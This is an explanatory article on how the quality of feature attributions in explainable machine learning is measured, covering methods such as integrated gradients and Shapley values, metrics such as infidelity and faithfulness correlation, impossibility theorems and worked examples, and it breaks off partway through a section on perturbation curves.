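# What attribution quality metrics measure in explainable machine learning: exact definitions, benchmarks and the problem of validation

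## What is a feature attribution, and what would it mean to measure its quality?

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input feature of a machine-learning model, that describes how much each feature mattered to a single prediction. For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and the attribution is shown as a heatmap over the picture. For a credit model, they might be income, debt and years in employment. Attribution is part of explainable machine learning, the field that tries to make the behaviour of opaque models understandable. Developers use attributions to find out whether a model relies on the wrong evidence. Attributions may also come to matter legally. Lenders in the United States must state their principal reasons when they refuse an application, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček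 and Biega, 2026) examines a bank's proposal to use attributions to select those reasons.

Dozens of methods produce attributions, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers have therefore proposed metrics that score attributions, hoping to tell good ones from bad.

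### The notation and the main methods

Let x = (x₁, …, x_d) be an input with d features. The score s(x) is the single model output being explained, such as the probability of the predicted class or its logit (the raw value the model converts into a probability). The class stays fixed when the input changes. An attribution is a vector φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d).

Most methods also need a baseline x′, a reference input whose values represent absent features, such as zeros, the mean of the data, or a black or blurred image. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify using a baseline by noting that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For a set S of features, let x_S be the input that keeps the features in S and sets all the others to their baseline values. Let x_∖S be the input that deletes S by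 setting its features to their baseline values and keeping the others.

Five methods come up again and again:

- The gradient gives each feature the partial derivative ∂s/∂xᵢ at x, the rate at which the score responds to a very small change in that feature.
- Integrated gradients averages this derivative along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies by the distance travelled: φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.
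- Occlusion deletes one feature at a time and records the drop: φᵢ = s(x) − s(x_∖{i}).
- LIME scores many altered copies of the input, gives more weight to the copies closest to x, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to those scores. The coefficients are the attribution.
- The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, is a feature's average effect on the score over all orders in which one can add the features to the baseline.

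The gradient measures a different kind of quantity from the other methods. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a linear model of future capital, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, for an investor who put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so it ranks the second investment higher, and an extra dollar there would add more to the final capital. But the first investment supplied $105,000 of that capital and the second only $10,000. The gradient is useful for deciding how to change the output, while explaining where the output came from requires each input's contribution.

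### Two attributions of one small model

Disagreement does not require a large network. Take a model with three binary features,

s(z) = 3·z₁ + 2·z₂·z₃,

and explain its score at (1,1,1), which is 5, against the baseline (0,0,0), where the score is 0. Feature 1 adds 3 whatever the others do. Features 2 and 3 add 2, but only when both are present.

Occlusion deletes each feature in turn and measures how far the score falls. Deleting feature 1 lowers the score from 5 to 2, a drop of 3. Deleting either feature 2 or feature 3 makes the product zero and lowers the score from 5 to 3, a drop of 2. The attribution is therefore (3,2,2).

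The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the six orders in which the features can be added. Feature 1 adds 3 in every order. Feature 2 adds 2 in the three orders where feature 3 comes before it and 0 in the other three, so its average is 1. By symmetry, feature 3 also averages 1, and the attribution is (3,1,1).

The other methods divide in the same way. If we allow fractional inputs, the gradient at (1,1,1) is (3,2,2) and integrated gradients gives (3,1,1). LIME's result depends on how it weights the inputs. Weighting all eight binary inputs equally gives (3,1,1), and the result approaches (3,2,2) as the weighting concentrates on (1,1,1).

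Neither attribution is right about every deletion, even though both were calculated correctly from a fully known model. Occlusion gives the correct drop of 2 points for deleting feature 2 alone, but its values add up to 7 when there are only 5 points to explain. The Shapley values add up to 5 and give the correct drop for deleting features 2 and 3 together, but they understate the drop for deleting either one alone. No attribution can be right about every deletion here, because it would need φ₂ = 2, φ₃ = 2 and φ₂ + φ₃ = 2. One number per feature can't represent the interaction between features 2 and 3. Ancona and colleagues prove the general version for the methods they study, which are right about every subset of features only when the model behaves linearly.

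Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which properties one wants an attribution to have. The answer also depends on the baseline. In their example, the product x₁·x₂ at (1,1), integrated gradients returns (1/2, 1/2) with the baseline (0,0) and (0,1) with the baseline (1,0). Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree above, but they can also differ. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1,3) with a zero baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ while the Shapley value splits it evenly, and they admit that preferring one result is somewhat subjective.

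This is a good argument against expecting a single best attribution, but some attributions are still worse than others. The vector (0,0,5) describes the three-feature model badly under any reading, because it assigns nothing to the feature that contributes most. A metric that reliably ruled out (0,0,5) would be useful even if it could not distinguish the better of (3,2,2) and (3,1,1).

### Why there is normally no ground truth

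An ordinary classifier is easy to grade because its test images come with labels, but explanations rarely have labels. *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a software library of that name, points out that the field lacks both ground truth data and an accepted definition of a correct explanation. These are separate problems. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) observes that labelling explanations for a large network would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning. That knowledge is what the explanation was supposed to provide. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, researchers therefore fall back on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different things. The three-feature model has only the second problem, because its formula is known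 but the definition of a correct explanation is still open.

People cannot tell whether an attribution is correct just by looking at it. If a heatmap for a photograph of a bird highlights an unexpected region, the attribution may be wrong, or it may accurately reflect a model that has learned to use irrelevant features. Such inspection conflates two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written justifications will produce plausible explanations, but they may have nothing to do with the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending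 will take the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning, in which case a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings have no place in a test of faithfulness, because a person who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it. Human-annotated "correct" explanations are also unsuitable because they record what the model ought to use, and an explanation has to work for wrong predictions too. Even an improvement in users' decisions is weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights don't show how the model reached its predictions.

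Their definition is still ambiguous. "Reasoning process" suggests the steps inside the model, whereas Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behaviour on an input. Most metrics measure only behaviour, by changing the input and recording the score, so they cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg list, without endorsing them, three assumptions that underlie existing tests. One, which would connect behaviour to reasoning, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. Another is that different parts of the input contribute independently, which is false for the product z₂·z₃. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no.

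### Axioms, metrics and what makes a metric good

One way round the missing ground truth is to lay down conditions in advance. An axiom is a condition that a method satisfies or does not, whatever the model and the data. The best known is completeness, the rule that attributions sum to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = s(x) − s(x′).

According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. One counterexample is enough to show that a method violates an axiom. The three-feature model is a counterexample for occlusion, because the two quantities that completeness requires to be equal are 7 and 5. Sundararajan and colleagues used the fundamental theorem of calculus to prove that integrated gradients satisfies completeness. They chose axioms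 because no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between errors caused by altering the data, by the model and by the attribution method.

Axioms require no computation, but many different attributions may satisfy a single one. For example, the vector (0,0,5) satisfies the sum rule perfectly. Several axioms together are needed to determine a method. Completeness (the sum rule), equal treatment of interchangeable features, zero for features without effect, and linearity jointly determine the Shapley value, given a rule for scoring partial sets of features. A different set of axioms determines integrated gradients, so the debate shifts from which attributions are right to which axioms to adopt.

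A metric takes a particular attribution, or a method's output on particular inputs, and returns a number for that model and that data. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes metrics from axioms in this way and proposes two widely used metrics. Infidelity is the mean squared error between the score change an attribution predicts and the change observed. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in an attribution when the input moves within a small radius. The distinction between axioms and metrics is not strict, since anyone can turn an axiom into a metric by measuring how badly an attribution violates it. For example, the completeness gap on the three-feature model is 2 for occlusion, 0 for the Shapley values and also 0 for (0,0,5).

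Every metric relies on an operationalisation, a formula or procedure that turns a general requirement such as faithfulness into a number. An operationalisation is valid if it measures the intended property and reliable if it gives consistent results. Suppose a metric counts the zeros in an attribution and calls the count "faithfulness". The count is the same on every run, so it is perfectly reliable, but it ranks (0,0,5) above both (3,2,2) and (3,1,1), whichever is most faithful to the model. Shanklin and colleagues point out that evidence of reliability does not show whether a metric specifies the right requirement. Reliability is much easier to check than validity, because repeating a measurement does not require knowing the correct answer.

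### The families of metrics in Quantus

The Python library Quantus groups published metrics into six families. In their 2023 comparison of libraries, Hedström and colleagues counted 27 metrics in Quantus. Version 0.6.0 has 37, according to the list in Quantus' *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*.

| Family | What its metrics test | 2023 paper | Version 0.6.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
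| Faithfulness | Whether features with larger attributions affect the model's output more | 9 | 12 |
| Robustness | Whether the attribution stays stable under slight changes to the input that barely move the output | 4 | 8 |
| Localisation | Whether the attribution falls inside a region marked in advance, such as a box around an object | 6 | 7 |
| Complexity | Whether the explanation uses few features | 3 | 3 |
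| Randomisation | Whether the attribution deteriorates when someone randomises the model's parameters or the data labels | 2 | 4 |
| Axiomatic | Whether the attribution fulfils conditions such as completeness | 3 | 3 |

The scheme groups metrics in two different ways. Dembinsky and colleagues, who sorted metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, note that faithfulness, robustness and complexity are properties one might want in an explanation, while the other three families collect tests that work in a similar way. They file localisation under plausibility. This fits Quantus' *User guidelines*, according to which an accurate explanation can get a poor localisation score if the model ignores the object in the box.

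The same guidelines warn that metrics are often published without source code, and sometimes without the parameter settings or a mathematical definition. The library's developers then have to fill the gaps with their own interpretation, which the original authors have not verified. Two papers that report a metric under the same name may therefore have computed different things. The guidelines also acknowledge that a formula may not measure what its author claims, for example when entropy is used as a proxy for the complexity of an explanation.

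### "Sensitivity" and "completeness"

Inconsistent terminology makes the subject harder to follow. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found papers that use the same term for different quantities. They also found that the same quantity can be called robustness in one paper, stability in another and fidelity in a third.

"Sensitivity" is the term used most inconsistently. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for an axiom: if an input and baseline differ in one feature and their scores differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Ancona and colleagues' sensitivity-n is a test that compares the summed attributions of n features with the score change from deleting them. Yeh and colleagues use "sensitivity" for instability, meaning how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. A method should therefore have sensitivity in the first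 sense but as little as possible in the third. Quantus puts sensitivity-n under faithfulness and max-sensitivity under robustness, and also uses "sensitivity" to describe the randomisation family.

Sensitivity also has an older meaning, which is the gradient itself. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of neural networks in geoscience, distinguishes this sensitivity from attribution by its units. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and attribution in units of output. The paper's example is the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the point (0,0). The gradient there is (1,0), so it is nonzero only for the first feature, but the whole output of 1 comes from the cosine of the second.

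The term "completeness" causes less confusion. It can mean the sum rule, which is also called summation to delta, efficiency, conservation or local accuracy, and is the special case of sensitivity-n in which n equals the number of features. But Dembinsky and colleagues use the word for how much of the model's reasoning an explanation captures, and Shanklin and colleagues have found it used as a synonym for faithfulness. An attribution can satisfy the sum rule and still miss much of the model's reasoning. For example, (0,0,5) sums to the full score but assigns zero to two of the three features that produced it.

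## Does the attribution predict how the output changes?

An attribution is easy to test if we read it as a prediction. If φ₂ = 2, deleting feature 2 should lower the model's score by 2, which anyone who can run the model can check. Several faithfulness metrics test attributions this way, and Shanklin and colleagues group them as "correspondence" criteria. The metrics differ in which changes to the input they include and how they measure the error, and these two choices largely determine which attribution ranks best.

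### From completeness to faithfulness correlation

Completeness is already a prediction of this kind, but it covers only one change, the deletion of all the features at once. Any vector with the right total passes. Ancona and colleagues extended the idea to smaller deletions. Let Δ(S) = s(x) − s(x_∖S) be the drop in the score when the features in S go to their baseline values. An attribution satisfies sensitivity-n if

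∑_{i∈S} φᵢ = Δ(S) for every set S of exactly n features.

With n = d this is completeness. With n = 1 it is the definition of occlusion.

A picture of a handwritten zero illustrates why the size of the set matters. Integrated gradients gave high attributions to the empty middle of the picture, which is good evidence for a zero, and occlusion did not. Ancona and colleagues suspected that each map was accurate for different deletions, because altering one central pixel may barely matter, while altering many of them together does.

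They took 100 random sets of n features from each input and computed the Pearson correlation between the two sides of the equation, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. They averaged the result over a thousand inputs per dataset and repeated this for values of n from one up to about 80% of the features. In every experiment, occlusion did best on small sets, and its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. For larger sets, they recommend integrated gradients and related methods. On a very shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods were equivalent and almost perfect at nearly every n, because the network behaved almost linearly. On Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a feature's effect.

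Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, turned this measurement into a general-purpose metric, now known as faithfulness correlation:

corr_{S : |S| = n} ( ∑_{i∈S} φᵢ , Δ(S) ).

The calculation is the same as Ancona and colleagues', except that the evaluator picks a single n and can use a baseline other than zero. Bhatt and colleagues sample the sets at random and warn that the estimate may be inaccurate because it leaves out most sets.

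A high correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because different attributions can both correlate perfectly with the changes in output. In the three-feature model s(z) = 3·z₁ + 2·z₂·z₃, deleting features 1, 2 and 3 separately lowers the score by 3, 2 and 2, and deleting the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} lowers it by 5, 5 and 2. The occlusion attribution (3,2,2) and the Shapley values (3,1,1) both have a correlation of exactly 1 with these drops, for single features and for pairs. The metric does rule out the bad attribution (0,0,5), which has a correlation of −0.5 in both cases.

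But (0,−1,−1) also has a correlation of 1 in both cases, even though it wrongly implies that feature 1 contributes nothing and that features 2 and 3 lower the score. This happens because every set has the same size. Adding a constant to every φᵢ shifts every sum by the same amount, which doesn't change the correlation. Bhatt and colleagues say they want the score change to be proportional to the summed attributions. That condition is stricter, and (0,−1,−1) fails it. Mixing set sizes would also help. Over single features and pairs together, the correlation for (0,−1,−1) falls to about 0.2.

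### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues replaced the correlation with a squared error and allowed much more general changes to the input. Let I be a random vector of amounts to subtract from x. Then

INFD(φ) = E_I [ ( Iᵀφ − ( s(x) − s(x − I) ) )² ].

The term Iᵀφ = ∑ Iᵢφᵢ is the drop that the attribution predicts, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better. Adding the same constant to every attribution value can now change the infidelity. For example, the drop that (0,−1,−1) predicts is off by 3 for each single-feature deletion, so its infidelity on those deletions is 3² = 9.

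The evaluator chooses the distribution of I. The perturbation can move the whole input to one baseline, a noisy version of that baseline or one of several baselines, or it can move only some of the features. For images, Yeh and colleagues propose removing square patches. They argue that deleting scattered pixels removes little information while the neighbouring pixels remain.

Because the formula multiplies φᵢ by the size of the change, φᵢ must be a rate, in units of score per unit of feature. In the investment example from Ancona and colleagues, multiplying the rate of 1.05 by the $100,000 withdrawn from the first investment correctly predicts a loss of $105,000. Using the contribution of $105,000 in place of the rate would predict a loss of $10.5 billion. If φᵢ is a contribution, Iᵢ must be coded differently, as 1 for a deleted feature and 0 for the others. Yeh and colleagues score the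 two kinds of attribution separately for this reason. In the three-feature model, the two codings are the same because every feature moves from 1 to 0.

### The attribution with the least infidelity

Since infidelity is a mean squared error, calculus gives the attribution that minimises it. Write Δ(I) for the observed drop s(x) − s(x − I). Differentiating with respect to φ and setting the result to zero gives

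2·E[ I ( Iᵀφ − Δ(I) ) ] = 0,

so E[IIᵀ]·φ = E[I·Δ(I)], and

φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ · E[I·Δ(I)].

This is ordinary linear regression without an intercept. The perturbations are the data, the score drops are the responses and the attribution is the vector of coefficients. The inverse exists only if the perturbations vary in every direction. If the perturbation I is always the same, there is one equation for d unknowns, and infinitely many attributions have zero infidelity.

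Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar methods are solutions of this regression for different perturbations:

| Perturbation | Attribution with the least infidelity |
| --- | --- |
| A vanishingly small change to one feature at a time | The gradient |
| Deletion of one feature at a time | Occlusion |
| Deletion of random subsets, with Shapley weights | Shapley values |
| Deletion of every feature at once | Any attribution that satisfies completeness |

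In the Shapley row, a set of k features gets a weight proportional to (d − 1) / (C(d,k)·k·(d − k)), where C(d,k) is the number of sets of that size. At k = d the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite. No probability distribution can include an infinite weight, so in practice the attribution must satisfy completeness exactly and fit the other deletions as well as it can. For three features, the six sets of one or two features have equal weights. Minimising the error on those six subject to completeness gives (3, 1, 1), the Shapley values. Without the completeness constraint the answer is (3.4, 1.4, 1.4), which adds up to 6.2 points instead of 5.

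The table below illustrates the consequences for a comparison, using the three-feature model. It gives the infidelity of three attributions when the perturbation deletes one feature, two features or all three, with every set of a given size equally likely.

| Attribution | One feature deleted | Two features deleted | Three features deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3,2,2) | 0 | 4/3 | 4 |
| (4,1,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
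| (3,1,1) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

When features are deleted in pairs, (3,2,2) predicts drops of 5, 5 and 4. The actual drops are 5, 5 and 2, so the squared errors are 0, 0 and 4, and their mean, the infidelity, is 4/3. Each attribution in the table has zero infidelity for one choice of deletions and a higher infidelity than another attribution for a different choice. No standard method produces (4,1,1), but it is the only attribution that correctly predicts the drops for all three pairs. An evaluator can calculate infidelity correctly and still justify a preference for Shapley values by deleting all the features at once, or for occlusion by deleting them one at a time.

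Averaging over all seven possible deletions doesn't single out one of the three attributions either, and it requires choosing how to weight the deletions. With equal weights, (4,1,1) and (3,1,1) tie at 4/7, (3,2,2) scores 8/7, and a fourth attribution, (3.25, 1.25, 1.25), has the lowest possible score, 5/14.

The choice of perturbation matters much less for attributions that are simply bad. The infidelity of (0,0,5) is 22/3 for single deletions and 34/3 for pairs, far worse than anything in the table. It escapes only when the perturbation deletes everything, where its error is zero. So infidelity can reject poor attributions under most perturbations, but a small difference between two reasonable ones means little until someone has said why those perturbations are the relevant ones. (Deletions can also create inputs unlike any the model was trained on, which is a separate problem.)

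### Why some error always remains

The best possible error of 5/14 is above zero because of the interaction term 2·z₂·z₃. Deleting features 2 and 3 together lowers the output by 2, the same as deleting either one alone, and sums of attributions cannot match all three drops. In general, an attribution can predict the drop for every subset exactly only if Δ(S) equals the sum of the single-feature drops for every S, meaning the features do not interact between the baseline and the input. Three attributions cannot in general match the drops for all seven nonempty subsets, and an image has far more subsets than pixels.

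Even simple interactions can cause this. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for single-feature attributions on very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It proposes attributing the score to groups of features instead. In the three-feature model, we can assign 3 points to feature 1 and 2 points to the pair {2,3}, with the pair's points lost if either member is removed. This attribution predicts all seven drops exactly. However, the right groups have to be found, and there are many more possible groups than features.

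### Infidelity scores on real networks

Yeh and colleagues compared attributions on 50 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). For contribution-type attributions, they perturbed square patches. In the table, SHAP is a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, and "Square" is the least-squares solution for those patches.

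| Attribution | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient × input | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| SHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | not computed |
| Square | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

Square ranks first because it minimises the metric directly, as Yeh and colleagues say. When they switched to the perturbation with Shapley weights, SHAP had the lowest infidelity, as the theory requires. Comparing the methods that were not fitted to the square patches is more informative. SHAP is clearly ahead among these, although it is optimal for another kind of deletion and may benefit from the similarity between the two. Integrated gradients beats the gradient on MNIST and matches it on the photographs. Scores cannot be compared across columns because infidelity is in squared units of the model's score.

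The reported infidelity scores ignore an attribution's overall scale, because Yeh and colleagues first multiplied each attribution by the constant that made it fit best, as their appendix explains. This is fair to methods whose scale is arbitrary, but (3,2,2) and (6,4,4) would get the same score. Deleting all the features at once would also be useless as a test, since any attribution with a non-zero total can be scaled to match a single drop in the output.

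They also ran a study to check whether infidelity agrees with what people can learn from an attribution. They built pictures with a photograph of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained two classifiers. One relied on the photograph. The other learned to rely on the caption because they replaced 60% of its training photographs at random. Tests with half of the picture missing confirmed this: the caption model was right 98% of the time with only the caption and 50% with only the photograph. Sixteen people then looked at predictions with four kinds of attribution and tried to infer which half the model had used.

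| Attribution | Infidelity | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Optimised for infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

The order is the same in both columns, and Yeh and colleagues conclude that infidelity generally aligns with human evaluation. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each person did one task for each combination of model and attribution, which gave 32 answers per attribution. The percentages correspond to 15, 16, 17 and 28 correct answers, and guessing would give 16. The three standard methods are therefore indistinguishable from guessing and from each other, so only the result for the optimised attribution supports the conclusion.

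That attribution had a considerable advantage because its perturbation removed either the left or right half of the picture, and the question people had to answer was "which half?" The study is good evidence that an attribution fitted to a particular question helps people answer that question. It provides little evidence about whether lower infidelity under some other perturbation would help people.

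### Predicting the size and the direction of an effect

A squared error combines mistakes about the size of effects with mistakes about their direction. The attribution (−3,−2,−2) orders the three features correctly by the size of their effects but gets every direction wrong. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) measured the two separately in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. Importance faithfulness is the rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions and the sizes of the measured effects. Directional faithfulness is the same correlation with the signs included.

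Xie and Al-Moubayed used 32,768 features from one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the model's internal activations as a long list of features, most of them zero at any moment. A probe, or small classifier, predicted from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and they used SHAP to explain its predictions. They then raised each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

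| Probe and attribution | Importance | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, SHAP | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear probe, its own weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Non-linear probe, SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Non-linear probe, integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |

The asterisks mark correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. SHAP weakly predicted the size of the effects but not their direction, while the linear probe's weights did the reverse. For the non-linear probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with each other much better (0.42 to 0.80) than any of them did with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right.

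Averaging explains part of the directional failure. The SHAP values in this table are averages over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe with weight wⱼ, the average equals wⱼ times the difference between the mean of feature j in those sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both groups are random samples of the same reviews, so the true difference is zero and the sign of the measured difference is largely chance. Multiplying wⱼ by this difference therefore destroys the information about direction. The probe's gradient is wⱼ itself, which predicts how the output changes when feature j is raised by a set amount.

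Results for individual sentences fit this reading. When Xie and Al-Moubayed deleted features that were active in a particular sentence, SHAP values for that sentence had a small positive directional correlation with the effects (0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the non-linear one), whereas the averaged values had a negative one (−0.31 and −0.44). The averaged values did better for importance, but the difference was significant only for the non-linear probe.

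They also edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing. When they removed a sentence's only sentiment word, SHAP did hardly better than guessing, at 0.52.

All these numbers compare SHAP's explanation of the probe with effects on GPT-2's own output. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch deliberately, because the language model is what researchers want to understand. But an attribution could describe the probe perfectly and still score zero if the probe relies on features that GPT-2 does not use to choose between the two words. The correlations were also fragile, and in repeated random draws of 20 features, none remained significant after correction. The distinction between size and direction is useful regardless of these figures, because a metric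 that takes absolute values cannot detect a wrong sign.

### What a complete attribution cannot reveal

Deleting a feature is usually a large change, and people often care about smaller ones. A rejected loan applicant may ask whether a slightly higher income would help. A doctor may ask whether a classifier reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. Attributions seem to answer such questions, and researchers have used them that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which researchers inferred from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria for clinical trials had no effect on patients' survival.

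Their theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness has its usual meaning, but may use an average over several baselines. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions. The gradient and occlusion are not complete, so the theorems do not apply to them.

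One feature is enough to see the idea. Compare three models at the input z = 1 with the baseline 0:

| Model | Near z = 1 | s(1) | s(0) | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: z everywhere | rises | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: 3z up to z = 0.5, then 2 − z | falls | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: 1 − z up to z = 0.5, then z | rises | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a single feature, completeness means the attribution must equal s(1) − s(0). Models A and B therefore get the same attribution, although they respond in opposite ways to a small increase in the feature. Models A and C get different attributions, although they are identical for every z above 0.5. So raising a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the score, and a model may use a feature whose attribution is zero.

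The argument extends to any number of features. If a model depends only on feature j, linearity reduces that feature's attribution to the one-feature case, and completeness then makes it equal to the score at x minus the average score at the baseline. Bending the function between the neighbourhood of x and the baseline can give that difference any value without changing the model's behaviour near x. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every local behaviour and every number, some model has that behaviour around x and that number as the feature's attribution.

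Their main theorem limits how well a user who has only the attribution can decide between two hypotheses about how the model responds to feature j near x. The worst-case probability of being right when the first hypothesis holds and the worst-case probability of being right when the second holds add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood in question, which is usually true because a baseline such as a black image is far from most inputs. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with a simple bent function elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models do not, and for them all the common methods recover the behaviour exactly.

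The theorem limits what a user can infer from an attribution. Integrated gradients satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, so Sarpong and Commey are not quite right to summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for a sufficiently small neighbourhood, the gradient distinguishes without error between models that respond noticeably to a feature and models that barely respond. Complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing. The gradient can fail for larger changes, such as deleting a feature. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 and is flat at the input. Its gradient at the input is zero, although deleting the feature lowers the output from 1 to 0.

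Models B and C are simple counterexamples, with one bend each, but training might still favour models whose attributions match their local behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues give two results that go beyond worst cases. In a family of simple polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to decide whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the correct answers by varying the feature by up to 10% of its range and running the model. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, a smoothed gradient and LIME were sometimes much better on the five tabular datasets,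 but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

The image results matter less because the features were single pixels, and few people use a heatmap to ask what one pixel does. The tabular results are harder to dismiss because users do ask about features such as those in a credit application. Neither result makes the attributions false, because completeness only requires them to account for the difference in output from the baseline, which is a different quantity from the model's local behaviour.

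*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning that some are close to linear combinations of others. Completeness cannot mean the sum rule here, because a ranking has no values to add up. The core proof takes four lines and relies on the Rashomon property, the existence of different models that fit the data about equally well. The proof assistant Lean has checked it.

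Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then querying the model about it. To find out whether the output reacts to feature j within a distance δ, sample n values of the feature in that range and run the model on each. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, and that only changes of at least ε matter. Their test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real change with probability

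1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs of the model are enough for a probability above 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs. Computing infidelity also requires many runs, and Yeh and colleagues used 1,000 perturbations to evaluate it. Someone with a specific question could use those runs to test changes that bear on it and answer it from the outputs, without an attribution.

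## What do tests that delete or keep the top-ranked features measure?

In many faithfulness tests, the evaluator ranks the features by attribution, deletes or keeps the highest-ranked ones, and records what happens to the model's score. Unlike infidelity, these tests don't compare the size of an attribution value with the size of a score change. They use attributions much as most people do, by looking at the brightest part of the heatmap or the first few features in a list.

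### Perturbation curves

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, divide an image into small regions and rank the regions by attribution. They then replace the regions one after another, starting with the most relevant. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is

AOPC = 1/(L+1) · ∑_{k=0}^{L} ( s(x) − s(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ),

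averaged over all the images in a dataset. This is the average drop in the score from step 0 to step L. If the ranking puts the regions the model relies on first, the score falls early and the area is large.

The three-feature model s(z) = 3·z₁ + 2·z₂·z₃, explained at (1,1,1), needs only three deletions:

| Deletion order | Drop after 0, 1, 2 and 3 deletions | AOPC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 3, 5, 5 | 3.25 |
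| 2, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 5, 5 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0, 2, 2, 5 | 2.25 |

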